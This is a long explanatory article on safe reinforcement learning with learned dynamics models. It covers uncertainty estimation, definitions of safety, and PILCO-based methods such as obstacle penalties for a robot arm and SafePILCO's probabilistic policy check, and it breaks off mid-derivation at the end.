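# Safe reinforcement learning with learned models of the environment

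## How a learned model can warn an agent of danger

Safe reinforcement learning studies how a machine can learn to act from experience without causing harm. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each moment it is in some state, such as a car's position and speed, and takes an action, such as pressing the brake. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that its designers set up to be high when things go well. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to maximize its total reward over time. The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

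An agent that learns from rewards alone has to experience a collision to learn that collisions are bad. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, observe that engineers often know in advance which states count as failures, such as a robot striking the objects around it, a car on the wrong side of the road, or a patient's blood glucose spiking. Yet a model-free algorithm, which keeps no representation of how its environment works, typically cannot use that knowledge and has to commit some violations before it learns to avoid them. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, argue that safe exploration is almost impossible with no prior knowledge of the environment, because the agent can only find out that a step is unsafe by taking it. An agent can make these mistakes harmlessly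 in an accurate simulator, but such simulators are rare for robots and self-driving cars, so the agent often has to learn in the real world, where even early failures can do harm. Researchers use the term "training-time safety" for avoiding failures during learning as well as after it.

A learned model is a function, fitted to data, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. By feeding each prediction back into the model, the agent can produce a rollout, a sequence of states and actions, without acting in the real environment. If a rollout ends with a car hitting a wall, the agent can discard the policy that led there without a real crash. However, the data come only from places where the agent has already been. An agent that has behaved carefully has little experience of danger, so its model is likely to be least accurate where a warning would matter most.

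### Which kind of model can foresee a hazard

Roboticists were fitting models to data well before safety became a research topic of its own. Nguyen-Tuong and Peters (2011), in *Model learning for robot control*, surveyed that work at a time when engineers still wrote most robot models by hand from the laws of physics. The laws were fine, but the robots no longer matched them: hydraulic tubes, elastic cable drives and friction all violate the assumption of rigid parts on ideal joints. The survey's starting point is the equation

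s′ = f(s, a) + ε

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, f the unknown rule by which the system moves, and ε random noise. Learning a model means estimating f from recorded triples of s, a and s′.

Nguyen-Tuong and Peters distinguish four kinds of model by their inputs and outputs. A forward model takes the state and action and returns the next state. An inverse model takes the current state and a desired next state and returns the action that leads from one to the other, which a robot arm needs to follow a given path. Inverse models can fail when several actions lead to the same result. For example, an arm with spare joints can reach a cup in many postures, and a regression that averages over them may produce a posture that misses the cup. Mixed models address this by pairing an inverse model with a forward model, which checks that the proposed action has the intended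 effect. Multi-step models predict a series of future states without measurements in between.

Forward and multi-step models are the kinds useful for predicting hazards. An inverse model starts from a destination already chosen, so it doesn't predict where a proposed action would lead. A forward model predicts this one step ahead, which is seldom enough, because by the time the next state is a collision, the agent usually can't avoid it.

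The simplest way to predict several steps ahead is to apply a one-step model repeatedly, but its errors accumulate. If each step enlarges an existing error by a tenth, an error of one centimetre grows to 2.6 centimetres after ten steps and to more than a metre after fifty. Thomas and colleagues point out that an imperfect prediction may also lie outside the range of the training data, and the agent then feeds it back into the model as input. A long rollout can therefore drift into the regions where the model is least reliable, even if it began within that range.

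A forward model can also mislead a planner when it predicts the average of several possible outcomes. The survey gives the example of a pendulum balanced upright, which will almost certainly fall to the left or to the right. An ordinary forward model returns the average of these two outcomes, in which the pendulum stays upright, so a planner that relied on the model would not account for the fall.

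Engineers already used forward models in two ways. The first was model predictive control, in which a computer searches at every moment for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over a fixed number of future steps. Nguyen-Tuong and Peters note that industry uses this method widely because it easily handles constraints, which can be as simple as staying on one side of a wall. The second was simulation. Andrew Ng and colleagues had taught a helicopter to hover upside down by testing control policies in complete rollouts from a learned model. They added noise to the predictions to make the result less sensitive to the model's errors.

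### A rover that predicts where its wheels will slip

One application in the survey comes close to a hazard warning. When a rover drives on loose sand, its wheels can slip, turning without moving it forward. The Mars rover Opportunity got stuck in a dune this way, with its wheels slipping 100%. *Slip Prediction Using Visual Information* (Angelova, Matthies and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that predicts slip on ground the rover has not yet reached. The program recognises the type of terrain from camera images, then estimates slip from the terrain's shape, using data from earlier drives on that type. On recordings from soil, sand, gravel and woodchips, the error was about 20% of the step size. The predictions were intended for a path planner, which could then treat ground with total slip as impassable.

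Twenty years later, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to Mars in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, training a neural network on 43,000 images from 45 kilometres of driving by the Perseverance rover. They measured slip by comparing how far the wheels had turned with how far the cameras showed the rover to have moved. Perseverance rarely slipped badly, because its human drivers and onboard planner kept it off bad ground. This lack of dangerous examples is the central difficulty of learning about danger from safe behaviour. An ordinary regression would have needed "more diverse and likely unsafe Martian traversal data", so the network learned to rank patches of ground by slip, which takes fewer extreme examples than predicting exact values. It also learned about hazards the rover never met, by distinguishing the ground it had crossed from the rocks and sand ripples that the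 drivers or planner had meant to avoid.

On drives held back for testing, the network gave a hazardous patch a higher score than a safe one 87% of the time, against 82% for the best earlier method. It missed about 30% of the hazardous patches. The network also helped steer a rover on Earth around several boulders, but that test took place mainly on flat ground, so it barely tested whether the network could help a rover avoid slip.

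Nguyen-Tuong and Peters say little about safety itself. They list it with robustness and stability among the real-world challenges for machine learning, and remark that learning algorithms for robots among people must be fail-safe or at least keep the risk of damage low. The remedies they discuss are better selection of input features and better handling of missing data. They do not define an unsafe state or give a method for keeping a robot out of one while it learns, but they do identify what such a method would need to address. They write that no data set can cover the complete state space, name uncertainty as a key open question that control researchers had not yet studied extensively, and complain that learned controllers often lack a proper analysis of stability. Deep neural networks have since replaced many of the regression techniques they compare, but the open questions remain relevant.

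### Four metres from a wall

A model has to predict danger that the agent's sensors cannot yet detect. For example, a car is driving towards a wall at 6 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. A car with speed v and braking deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so this one needs 36/8, or 4.5 metres. When it is 4 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything and no sensor reports a fault, but it will hit the wall at 2 metres per second even if it brakes fully from that moment.

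A state like this is irrecoverable. Thomas and colleagues, who use a similar picture of a car and a pedestrian, define an irrecoverable state as one that is not itself a failure but from which every possible sequence of actions leads to one. An unsafe state, by contrast, is the failure itself: the collision. (Usage varies. For Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet reached the ground is still in a "safe" state, though not in a "viable" one. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) keeps the word "safe" for states from which the agent can avoid failure for good.)

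An engineer can mark the unsafe states without knowing any mechanics, for example by noting where a wall is, but can't mark the irrecoverable states this way. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) makes explicit that the unsafe states and the dynamics f together determine exactly which states are irrecoverable. A model is so useful because an agent that knows the unsafe states can use a good estimate of f to work out the irrecoverable ones.

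The model also need not predict very far ahead. Thomas and colleagues point out that the driver only has to look ahead by the time the car takes to stop. Here that is a second and a half, or fifteen steps at ten predictions per second, which limits how much error accumulates. The argument depends on failures following soon after the point of no return, so it would not help with a hazard that takes hours to unfold, such as a slow leak.

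Whether the car is in danger also depends on its policy. At 10 metres from the wall the car can still stop, but it will crash if its policy never brakes. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes states that are safe now from states that remain safe under the current policy. Checking a policy in a model means checking whether states remain safe under that policy.

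Now suppose the agent knows only that its brakes slow the car by between 3 and 5 metres per second per second. To be certain of stopping, it has to plan for 3, so it must allow 36/6, or 6 metres. If the true figure is 4, the car needs only 4.5 metres, and the agent's uncertainty keeps it from using 1.5 metres of safe road. Some test stops, begun well clear of the wall, narrow the range to between 3.8 and 4.2. The agent now has to allow 36/7.6, or about 4.74 metres, which is 24 centimetres more than the car needs if the true figure is 4. Lowering the upper end of the range to 4.2 does not reduce this distance, because the agent plans for the weakest braking in the range.

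Yang and colleagues turned this exchange into a general procedure. Their "feasible zone" is the set of states and actions from which the agent can stay safe under every outcome the model still allows. The agent collects data inside the zone, the data narrow the range of possible outcomes, and the zone grows. This cycle repeats until neither the range nor the zone changes. In tests on three small simulated systems, the agent never violated a constraint, but how much of the safe region it found depended heavily on the starting model. For a pendulum, the procedure found 52% of the true feasible zone when the starting model allowed for errors of three grid steps in each prediction, but only 10% when it allowed for four. On a simpler system that moves along a line, a less precise starting model only slowed the process, and the agent always found the whole zone if it began with exact knowledge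 of a small patch around the resting point. Without that knowledge, it found 0.04% of the zone.

Yang and colleagues prove that the zone cannot grow unless data from inside it carry information about the outside. This requires assuming continuity, which means that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Engineers usually express this assumption as a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the outcome can change as the state and action change. Someone has to choose that constant, and if it is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. If it is too large, the agent can rule out very little from its data. Raising the constant for the pendulum's actions from 2 to 3 cut the discovered share of the zone from 52% to under 10%.

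### Uncertainty that data can remove, and noise that they cannot

The range from 3 to 5 describes the agent's uncertainty about its brakes. Real brakes also vary from one stop to the next with dust, damp and temperature. Suppose the deceleration in a single stop differs from the average by about 0.3 metres per second per second. After a hundred test stops, the agent can estimate the average to within about 0.03, but the next stop will still differ from it by about 0.3. Uncertainty about the average is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. It comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. The variation between stops is the noise ε in the survey's equation, and no amount of testing removes it. The agent needs a safety margin that covers both, but more data can reduce only the part that covers model uncertainty.

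A planner that only has to avoid danger has little need to distinguish uncertainty due to limited knowledge from uncertainty due to measurement noise. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026), on off-road driving, penalises predictive variance from either source. The Mars network of Chiu and colleagues scores each patch of ground by the predicted slip or the spread of the prediction, whichever is larger, so uncertain ground counts as bad ground. An agent that explores to improve its model does need the distinction, because visiting unfamiliar ground improves the model, while visiting ground that is merely noisy may teach it nothing. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for model uncertainty to draw the agent towards places it has not seen. With that reward, a toy racing car learned a difficult parking manoeuvre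 in 20 trials. Near a cliff, however, the same uncertainty ought to deter the agent, and much of safe exploration consists of deciding when to seek uncertainty and when to avoid it.

To use model uncertainty at all, one has to estimate it. A Gaussian process is a regression method that gives each prediction a mean and an error bar, and the error bar widens away from the data. It rests on a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two situations are. Write z for a state together with an action, K for the table of similarities among all the data points, κ(z) for the list of similarities between z and those points, y for the observed outcomes, ν for the variance of the noise and I for the identity matrix. The prediction μ and its error bar σ are then

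μ(z) = κ(z)ᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − κ(z)ᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ κ(z)

The second formula starts with the uncertainty before any data and subtracts the amount by which the data reduce it. With an initial uncertainty of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single observation, the error bar shrinks to 0.10 at the observed point. It is 0.87 in a situation half as similar and stays at 1 in an entirely unfamiliar one. The formula does not include the outcomes y, so for a fixed kernel the error bar depends on which situations the agent has observed, not on how surprising the results were. If the kernel treats a patch of ice as similar to dry asphalt, the error bar on the ice will be too small.

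Gaussian processes also become slow with large data sets, since the computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. PILCO, a 2011 method for robot control, still used them for planning. For larger systems, most researchers now use an ensemble, which is several neural networks trained on the same data. The networks start from different random values and are trained on the data in different orders, so they learn slightly different functions. Their predictions match where data are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere, so the spread of the predictions serves as the measure of model uncertainty. Each network can also output a variance, which estimates the noise.

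The networks in an ensemble are not guaranteed to disagree where their predictions are wrong. On small classification problems, *Can we trust our models?* (2026) compared where models were uncertain with where they made errors. An ensemble of neural networks was uncertain in roughly the right region, but its errors lay in slightly different places. The uncertainty of a Bayesian logistic regression matched its errors almost perfectly, though the data suited its assumptions particularly well. A random forest's uncertainty matched its errors poorly.

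Proofs of safety need more than a rough match. They usually assume a calibrated model, which means that for some multiplier β

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a)

holds for every state and action at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen beforehand. In words: once somebody has scaled the error bars by β, they contain the truth everywhere, except with a small stated probability. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) describes the assumption as very common and crucial, because without it the error bars are no provable guide to exploration.

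The braking range is a simple example of a calibrated model. If the true deceleration is 4 metres per second squared, the range from 3 to 5 contains it, and a car that keeps 6 metres from the wall is safe. If the road is wet and the true deceleration is 2.5, the car needs 7.2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.4 metres per second. A deceleration of 5.5 is also outside the range, but it does no harm because the car merely stops early. Yang and colleagues observe more generally that a model can be wrong about the dynamics without loss of safety, as long as its worst case is at least as bad as what really happens.

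Choosing β is a weak point. Formulas exist for Gaussian processes, but they require an assumed upper limit on how complicated f can be. The practical alternative is to set the error bars by measurement. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) widens them until they contain at least 95% of a set of observations not used in the fitting. This is sensible, but it establishes less than the inequality requires, because the held-out observations come from places the system has visited, and the 95% is an average that can hide a cluster of misses in one region. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) makes a related point about a weaker, statistical sense of "calibrated", in which predictions only have to be right on average. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a model can pass this test while still making mistakes that more data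 would correct. Calibration can be tested in regions like those the system has visited, but extending the result to unfamiliar regions depends on an assumption about how similar they are.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Even a perfect model would not determine what the agent should use it to achieve. Researchers use "safety" to mean at least three different things, and a policy can satisfy one while violating another.

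The most common meaning in reinforcement learning concerns expected cost. The agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It must maximise the total reward while the expected total cost stays under a limit d, the safety budget. This formulation is the constrained decision process, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to work by Altman in 1999. Algorithms typically solve it by turning the limit into a price. If J_r is a policy's expected total reward and J_c its expected total cost, they look for

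min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies, of J_r − λ(J_c − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily the algorithm penalizes cost. The algorithm raises λ while the agent's cost is above the limit, which discourages high-cost behaviour, and lowers it when the cost is below the limit.

A hypothetical warehouse cart has two policies. The fast one earns 10 points per run and hits a shelf in 4 runs out of 100, while the slow one earns 8 points and never hits anything. If the limit is 0.05 collisions per run, the fast policy satisfies it with 0.04. The penalty per collision then falls to zero and the cart always drives fast. Over a thousand runs it has about 40 collisions, each an unsafe state, yet it fully meets its safety constraint. If the limit is tightened to 0.01, the penalty rises to 50 points per collision, at which the two policies score the same. The best solution is then to drive fast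 on one run in four, which still causes about ten collisions in a thousand runs, and only a limit of zero would rule them out.

Some researchers replace the expected cost with a measure of risk. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that one option is the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. The fast cart has an average cost of 0.8 in the worst 5% of its runs, so a limit of 0.05 on this average would forbid it. Eisele and colleagues object that constraint methods secure safety "only in expectation". Also, if the algorithm learns about costs only by incurring them, the penalty for collisions rises during training only after collisions have happened.

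Safety can also mean that the agent never enters an unsafe state, so good runs cannot make up for bad ones. Yang and colleagues apply this definition to every policy the agent tries during learning, not just to the final one. The definition suits systems whose disturbances have a known limit. If the noise can occasionally be arbitrarily large, the strongest possible guarantee is a high probability of avoiding failure over a limited time. The time limit matters because small risks add up. At ten steps per second, a failure probability of one in 100,000 per step gives a 30% chance of failure within an hour.

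Control engineers often use "safety" to mean stability. A system is stable around a chosen state if, when it starts nearby, it stays nearby and eventually settles there, as a balancing robot returns upright after a push. Engineers can certify stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the system moves. Stability keeps a system from running out of control, but it does not by itself account for obstacles. A stable robot arm could still hit a person on its way back to its resting position. A system can also avoid obstacles without being stable, like a car that circles an empty car park forever without settling in one place.

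## PILCO: a robot arm that plans around obstacles

PILCO, short for "probabilistic inference for learning control", trains a robot's policy almost entirely inside a learned model. Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced it in 2011 to reduce the time robots spend practising, which is slow and wears them out. They did not design it for safety, and its standard cost function measures only the distance to a target. However, PILCO predicts both where a policy will take the robot and how uncertain that prediction is, so one can use it to estimate the risk of a collision in advance. In the same year, the two researchers and Dieter Fox used it to keep a cheap robot arm from hitting a tower of blocks. A group in Oxford later used its predictions to reject risky policies before running them.

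### One round of learning

Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe the method in full. The robot first acts at random for a few seconds while a computer records its states and actions. From then on the algorithm repeats a cycle:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to all the data so far.
2. Use this model to predict where the current policy would take the robot and what that would cost.
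3. Adjust the policy to lower the predicted cost, and return to step 2 until no adjustment helps.
4. Run the policy once on the real robot and add the recording to the data.

Only step 4 moves the robot.

The second step is the hardest. From a known state, the Gaussian process gives a bell curve for the next state. One step later the starting point is itself uncertain, and a nonlinear function turns a bell curve into some other shape, which may be lopsided or have two humps. That shape has no convenient formula, but its mean and variance do. PILCO computes these two numbers exactly and carries on with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance, an approximation known as moment matching. If μ is the mean of the predicted state and Σ its covariance, the update is

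μ(t+1) = μ(t) + μ_Δ

Σ(t+1) = Σ(t) + Σ_Δ + C + Cᵀ

where μ_Δ and Σ_Δ describe the predicted change in the state, and C is the covariance between the state and that change.

The term C accounts for the policy's corrections. Suppose the predicted position of an arm has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the policy halves any deviation at each step. The change in position then has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −2 with the position. The new variance is 4 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 1, so the standard deviation falls to 1 centimetre. Noise and model uncertainty increase Σ_Δ, which widens the spread again.

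Repeating the update gives a bell curve for every step of the trial, and the algorithm adds up the expected cost under each one. Because every operation in this chain has a formula, the chain rule gives the exact slope of the approximate total cost J with respect to the policy's parameters θ:

dJ/dθ = Σₜ [ (∂Eₜ/∂μₜ)(dμₜ/dθ) + (∂Eₜ/∂Σₜ)(dΣₜ/dθ) ]

Here Eₜ is the expected cost at step t. The formula includes how a small change in each parameter would shift and widen all later predictions. One calculation gives the best direction of change for all parameters, so the policy can have many of them.

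The standard test was the cart-pole swing-up. A pole hangs freely from a cart on a track, and the cart has to move back and forth to swing the pole up and then keep it balanced. PILCO learned this on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of interaction, with a policy of 305 parameters. The fastest earlier method that learned from scratch needed 125 seconds, according to the comparison in *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013).

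Short practice reduces the opportunities for accidents, but the first trials are still random and unchecked. The survey recommends learning from scratch only if the robot is fairly robust to initial arbitrary movements. In one simulation, a unicycle fell over quickly in each of its five random trials. After about 20 trials, or 30 seconds of riding, it stayed upright in roughly 93% of 1,000 tests. PILCO used data that included falls to learn how to prevent them, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so for a machine weighing more than 30 kilograms.

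### Averaging over many possible models

Most earlier planners chose the single model that best fitted the data and treated it as correct. Where data are sparse, very different functions can fit equally well, so the choice is close to arbitrary. Roboticists call the resulting errors model bias. A policy search minimises predicted cost, so it tends to favour policies whose cost the model underestimates. The survey describes learned models with negative masses or negative friction, in which movement creates energy. The search then relies on "perpetuum mobiles" that do not exist on the real robot.

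A Gaussian process represents infinitely many functions that fit the data, weighted by how plausible they are. PILCO averages the predictions over all of them. A policy that works only if friction is negative would succeed under a few of these functions and fail under the rest, so it scores poorly on average.

Deisenroth and colleagues tested how much averaging over model uncertainty matters on the simulated cart-pole. PILCO learned the task in 94.52% of cases with the averaging. When they kept the Gaussian process but discarded its model uncertainty, the success rate was zero. Random actions had hardly ever brought the pole near the upright position, so the model had to extrapolate. Its single best guess predicted essentially arbitrary movements that stayed far from the target, where small changes to the policy didn't affect the cost, so learning stalled. The experiment didn't measure accidents,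 but a model that makes wrong predictions about how to reach the target, and treats them as certain, is unlikely to be more accurate about obstacles along the way.

Planning with model uncertainty is older than PILCO. Jeff Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1997) treated uncertainty about the model as noise in the system. His planner divided the state space into discrete cells, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. PILCO uses his treatment of uncertainty but does not need the cells.

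PILCO treats its model's error as independent noise at each step, but the error often stays the same from step to step. Suppose a model's prediction of how far an arm moves in each step has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation after ten steps is about 3.2 centimetres. If the error is the same at every step, nothing cancels, and the standard deviation should be 10 centimetres. PILCO can therefore underestimate model uncertainty, as its developers acknowledge. The survey describes an alternative that draws one plausible model at random and keeps it for a whole rollout. This preserves persistent errors, but a computer can only draw a limited number of models.

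### Sampled and calculated predictions

The more common way to predict a policy's cost is to sample models and simulate many rollouts, each with different random disturbances, then average the costs. PEGASUS fixes the random numbers beforehand so that every policy faces the same disturbances, which makes comparisons fairer. The average approaches the correct expected cost as the number of rollouts grows, and many computers can share the work. However, Deisenroth and colleagues put the practical limit at about 50 policy parameters, because slopes estimated from samples are too noisy to guide a larger search. Calculated predictions, such as PILCO's, are only approximate for nonlinear systems, but their exact slopes make it possible to train thousands of parameters.

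The choice of approximation also affects safety. An alternative to moment matching approximates the model with a straight line around the current mean. It was five to ten times faster in the 2015 tests, but the predicted spread is often too narrow. According to the survey, policies trained this way can be too aggressive and damage real robots. They also succeeded less often on the cart-pole, in about 83% of runs compared with 95% for moment matching.

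The survey recommends Gaussian processes or a Bayesian form of local regression for planning beyond the data, because their error bars widen there. When a model lacks credible error bars, researchers often heavily penalize all states outside the data, which keeps the policy where the model is reliable but also prevents it from exploring. Bagnell and Schneider used such penalties in 2001 for a hovering helicopter, even though they planned with a distribution of models. The helicopter swayed much less under their controller than under one trained on the single best model.

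According to the survey, one advantage of models is that policies can be tested in them "without the risk of damaging the robot". The risk returns in step 4 of PILCO's cycle, when the policy runs on the real robot. Its size then depends on the model's assumptions, most importantly that the dynamics are smooth. The survey's successful cases were helicopters, blimps and robot arms, whose motion changes gradually, but a foot that touches the ground or a hand that strikes a table changes speed almost at once. Collisions are therefore among the events that a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel predicts worst. The robot-arm experiment avoided much of this problem because the planner was given the obstacles' locations and did not need to learn about them from impacts.

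### Stacking blocks without hitting the tower

Deisenroth, Rasmussen and Fox (2011), in *Learning to Control a Low-Cost Manipulator using Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used a plastic arm that cost about $370. In each five-second trial, the arm had to carry a foam block to the top of a tower and release it. The arm had no sensors in its joints, and a tap on its base made the gripper swing by about 2 centimetres. A depth camera located the block in the gripper. The state consisted only of the block's position in space, and the actions were commands sent to four motors twice a second.

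In the safety experiment the arm started below the top of the tower, so that a straight path to the target would have struck the uppermost block. The researchers gave the algorithm the tower's position in advance and added a penalty to the cost for each block already in it:

c(x) = −Σ (rewards near the target) + Σ ιⱼ exp(−½ (x − mⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − mⱼ))

Here mⱼ is the centre of block j, S sets how far the penalty reaches, and ιⱼ sets the penalty's weight, which was 1 for every block. The penalty is shaped like a bell curve, as is PILCO's predicted distribution over states, so PILCO can compute the average penalty exactly and the rest of the method stays unchanged.

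This addition changes the effect of uncertainty. Consider a one-dimensional penalty with a width of 0.25 metres around an obstacle, and a predicted position 1 metre away from it. If the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.1 metres, the expected penalty is about 0.001. If it is 0.5 metres, the expected penalty rises to 0.09, because part of the predicted spread now overlaps the obstacle. The planner therefore keeps its distance from obstacles when the model is uncertain. Uncertainty has the opposite effect around a target. A policy that is predicted to end up far from the target scores better when its outcome is uncertain, because any overlap with the target counts as a possible success. This makes PILCO explore without being instructed to, and the two effects together draw it towards unfamiliar places unless an obstacle is nearby.

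If the predicted position is in the middle of the obstacle, the expected penalty falls from 0.93 with the small standard deviation to 0.45 with the large one. A policy heading for a collision can therefore lower its penalty by becoming less predictable, so the penalty does not always encourage caution.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each of five blocks, numbered 2 to 6 because block 1 was already in place. Each training run had one random trial and ten trials with a learned policy. They did this from four random starting points, which gave 40 learned trials per block, and repeated the process without the penalties for comparison. After training, they tested each policy ten times.

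| Block | Collisions in 40 training trials, without penalties | Collisions in 40 training trials, with penalties | Blocks deposited in tests, without penalties | Blocks deposited in tests, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 43% | 97% |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 5 | 18 | 3 | 47% | 70% |
| 6 | 21 | 1 | 33% | 97% |

The penalties reduced collisions during training from 75 in 200 trials to 7 in 200. The arm also deposited more blocks with them, although both versions brought the block about equally close to its target, within 0.6 to 1.4 centimetres on average. Without the penalties, the arm often clipped the top block on the way. With the penalties, the arm started to improve one or two trials later.

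The comparison shows the value of knowing where the tower is as much as the value of the model. The version without penalties could find out about the tower only by hitting it. The model let the arm use knowledge of the tower from the first learned trial, when the arm had moved for only a few seconds and the predictions were still very uncertain.

Seven collisions remained. Deisenroth and colleagues write that under their method collisions can be "discouraged, but not strictly excluded". (In the 2015 article they recall that the arm never hit an obstacle in training, which does not match their earlier count.) The planner accepts a penalty whenever the expected reward outweighs it. In the terms of the previous section, this is safety as expected cost, and somebody has to choose the penalty per collision. The model also had no information about the position of the elbow. The penalties applied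 to the block in the gripper, but the researchers counted a collision whenever any part of the arm touched the tower.

### Checking a policy before it runs

*Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017) adds a check to PILCO that estimates the probability of a collision and blocks the policy from running if it is too high. The user specifies in advance the set of safe states and the required probability of staying in it, for example 90%. The method learns the dynamics entirely from data.

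The model already supplies a bell curve for each step, so the probability of being safe at that step is the part of the curve that lies in the safe set. Suppose there is a wall at 1.0 metre, and the model predicts that the arm will be at 0.8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. The wall is two standard deviations away, and the chance of reaching it is 2.3%. For a whole trial the method multiplies the probabilities of all the steps:

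Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

A trial of five steps, each with a 98% chance of being safe, has about a 90% chance of staying safe throughout, which just meets the requirement. With the same risk per step, a trial of 25 steps would have only a 60% chance. To reach 90% over 25 steps, the risk per step has to be about 0.4%, and the arm has to stay 26 centimetres from the wall instead of 20.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, but an arm that is too close to the wall now will probably still be too close half a second later. This dependence matters little when the risks are small. If each of five steps really has a 2% risk, the total risk is at most 10%, however the steps depend on each other, so the probability of staying safe is at least 90%. The accuracy of the check therefore depends mainly on the figures for the single steps.

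The policy search then maximises R + ξQ, where R is the expected reward and ξ is the weight on safety. If the resulting policy fails the check, the algorithm raises ξ and searches again without running the policy on the robot. If the policy passes by a comfortable margin, the algorithm runs it and lowers ξ for the next round. The weight works much like the Lagrange multiplier in a constrained decision process, but predicted collisions can raise it before any real ones happen.

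Polymenakos and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In the first task, the algorithm drove one of two cars approaching a junction and had to cross it without both cars being in it at once. They made 48 training runs of up to 15 trials each and compared the method with fixed penalties like those of the block-stacking arm. With a penalty weight of 1, the cars collided in 614 of 720 trials. With a weight of 10 they collided in 32, and with a weight of 20 in 81, so a heavier penalty was not reliably safer. The version with the check had 30 collisions in 526 trials. In one of the 48 runs, it never found a policy that passed the check, so it never ran one.

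With the check, collisions occurred in 5.7% of trials, slightly more than the 4.4% with the best fixed penalty. Its advantage is that it didn't require trying several penalty weights to find the right one, which would have caused several hundred crashes on a real road. It also kept the collision rate below the permitted 10% and had a somewhat lower average driving cost than the weight of 10.

The second task was to heat two rooms from a shared air supply. One room started at 15°C and had to reach 20°C. The other started at 20°C and could not exceed 20.5°C. Ordinary PILCO overheated the second room in 4.5 of 5 trials on average. A hand-tuned penalty and the new method both prevented this completely. The new method was almost as accurate as ordinary PILCO, with a typical temperature error of 0.95 degrees compared with 0.94, while the hand-tuned penalty had an error of 1.24 degrees.

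The third task used a simulated swimming robot with two joints. When the joint angles were unlimited, the robot often bent the first joint with full force and used it as a paddle. This earned a high reward early on but left the robot stuck in that position, still straining against its joints. With a limit on the angles and a permitted risk of 10%, the new method broke the limit in one trial out of ten on average. A user who permits a 10% risk should expect a rate close to that, because the algorithm adjusts ξ to trade any spare safety margin for reward.

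The count for the swimmer excludes ten initial trials, which used random actions to collect the first data. The method cannot check these actions because it has no model yet. It therefore reduces failures during learning, but it does not make training safe from the first movement unless a person or an existing controller provides the initial data.

Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues (2020) later released the method as a Python package, *SafePILCO*. It takes any environment with a standard interface, the constraints, the permitted risk and a reward function written as a formula. The reward requirement is restrictive because many tasks give their reward in jumps, such as one point for every moment a pole stays up, so the developers had to design smooth substitutes for training. In their own tests, the cars and the heating system never broke a constraint. The check blocked an average of 1.4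 proposed trials for the cars and none for the heating. The swimmer, with a permitted risk of 20%, broke its limits 0.4 times per training run of up to 12 trials. Most later systems use ensembles instead of the Gaussian process.

### When the predicted spread is too narrow

Two years after proposing the check, three of its authors helped identify a problem with it. In *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019) point out that moment matching can understate the uncertainty, so the check can let unsafe policies through.

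Their example is a system with one state variable x. If x lies between −1 and 1, the next state is x⁴ with the sign of x, so the system quickly settles at zero. If x lies outside that range, it never changes. The starting point is uncertain, with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.6, so about 20% of starting points lie outside the range and stay there. The true distribution soon consists of a large peak at zero and two separate groups further out.

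Moment matching replaces this with a single bell curve at every step. The first bell curve has the correct variance, but only 13% of its area lies outside the range. The next step starts from that 13%, as if the missing 7% had moved back inside. The figure falls to 6% after the second step and 0.6% after the third. A planner would therefore predict that the system is almost certain to settle at zero, when it actually fails to do so one time in five.

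This seems to contradict the 2015 article, in which Deisenroth and colleagues call moment matching "typically a conservative approximation". Both claims can be true of different systems. When Polymenakos and colleagues tried a system whose states did follow bell curves, moment matching enclosed nearly all the simulated paths. Deisenroth and colleagues also observe that PILCO tends to learn policies that bring the robot's possible paths together, because the cost function penalizes a wide spread near the target, and a single bell curve then fits well. But this happens late in learning. Early on, the paths can split into separate groups, as in the article's double-pendulum example. The approximation is therefore least accurate in the first trials, when the robot most needs the check.

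The 2019 paper offers a bound that does not assume any particular shape. It starts from a single predicted path and draws a box around each point on it, with a half-width Kₜ at step t. Let eₜ be the distance between the predicted state and the actual one. Then

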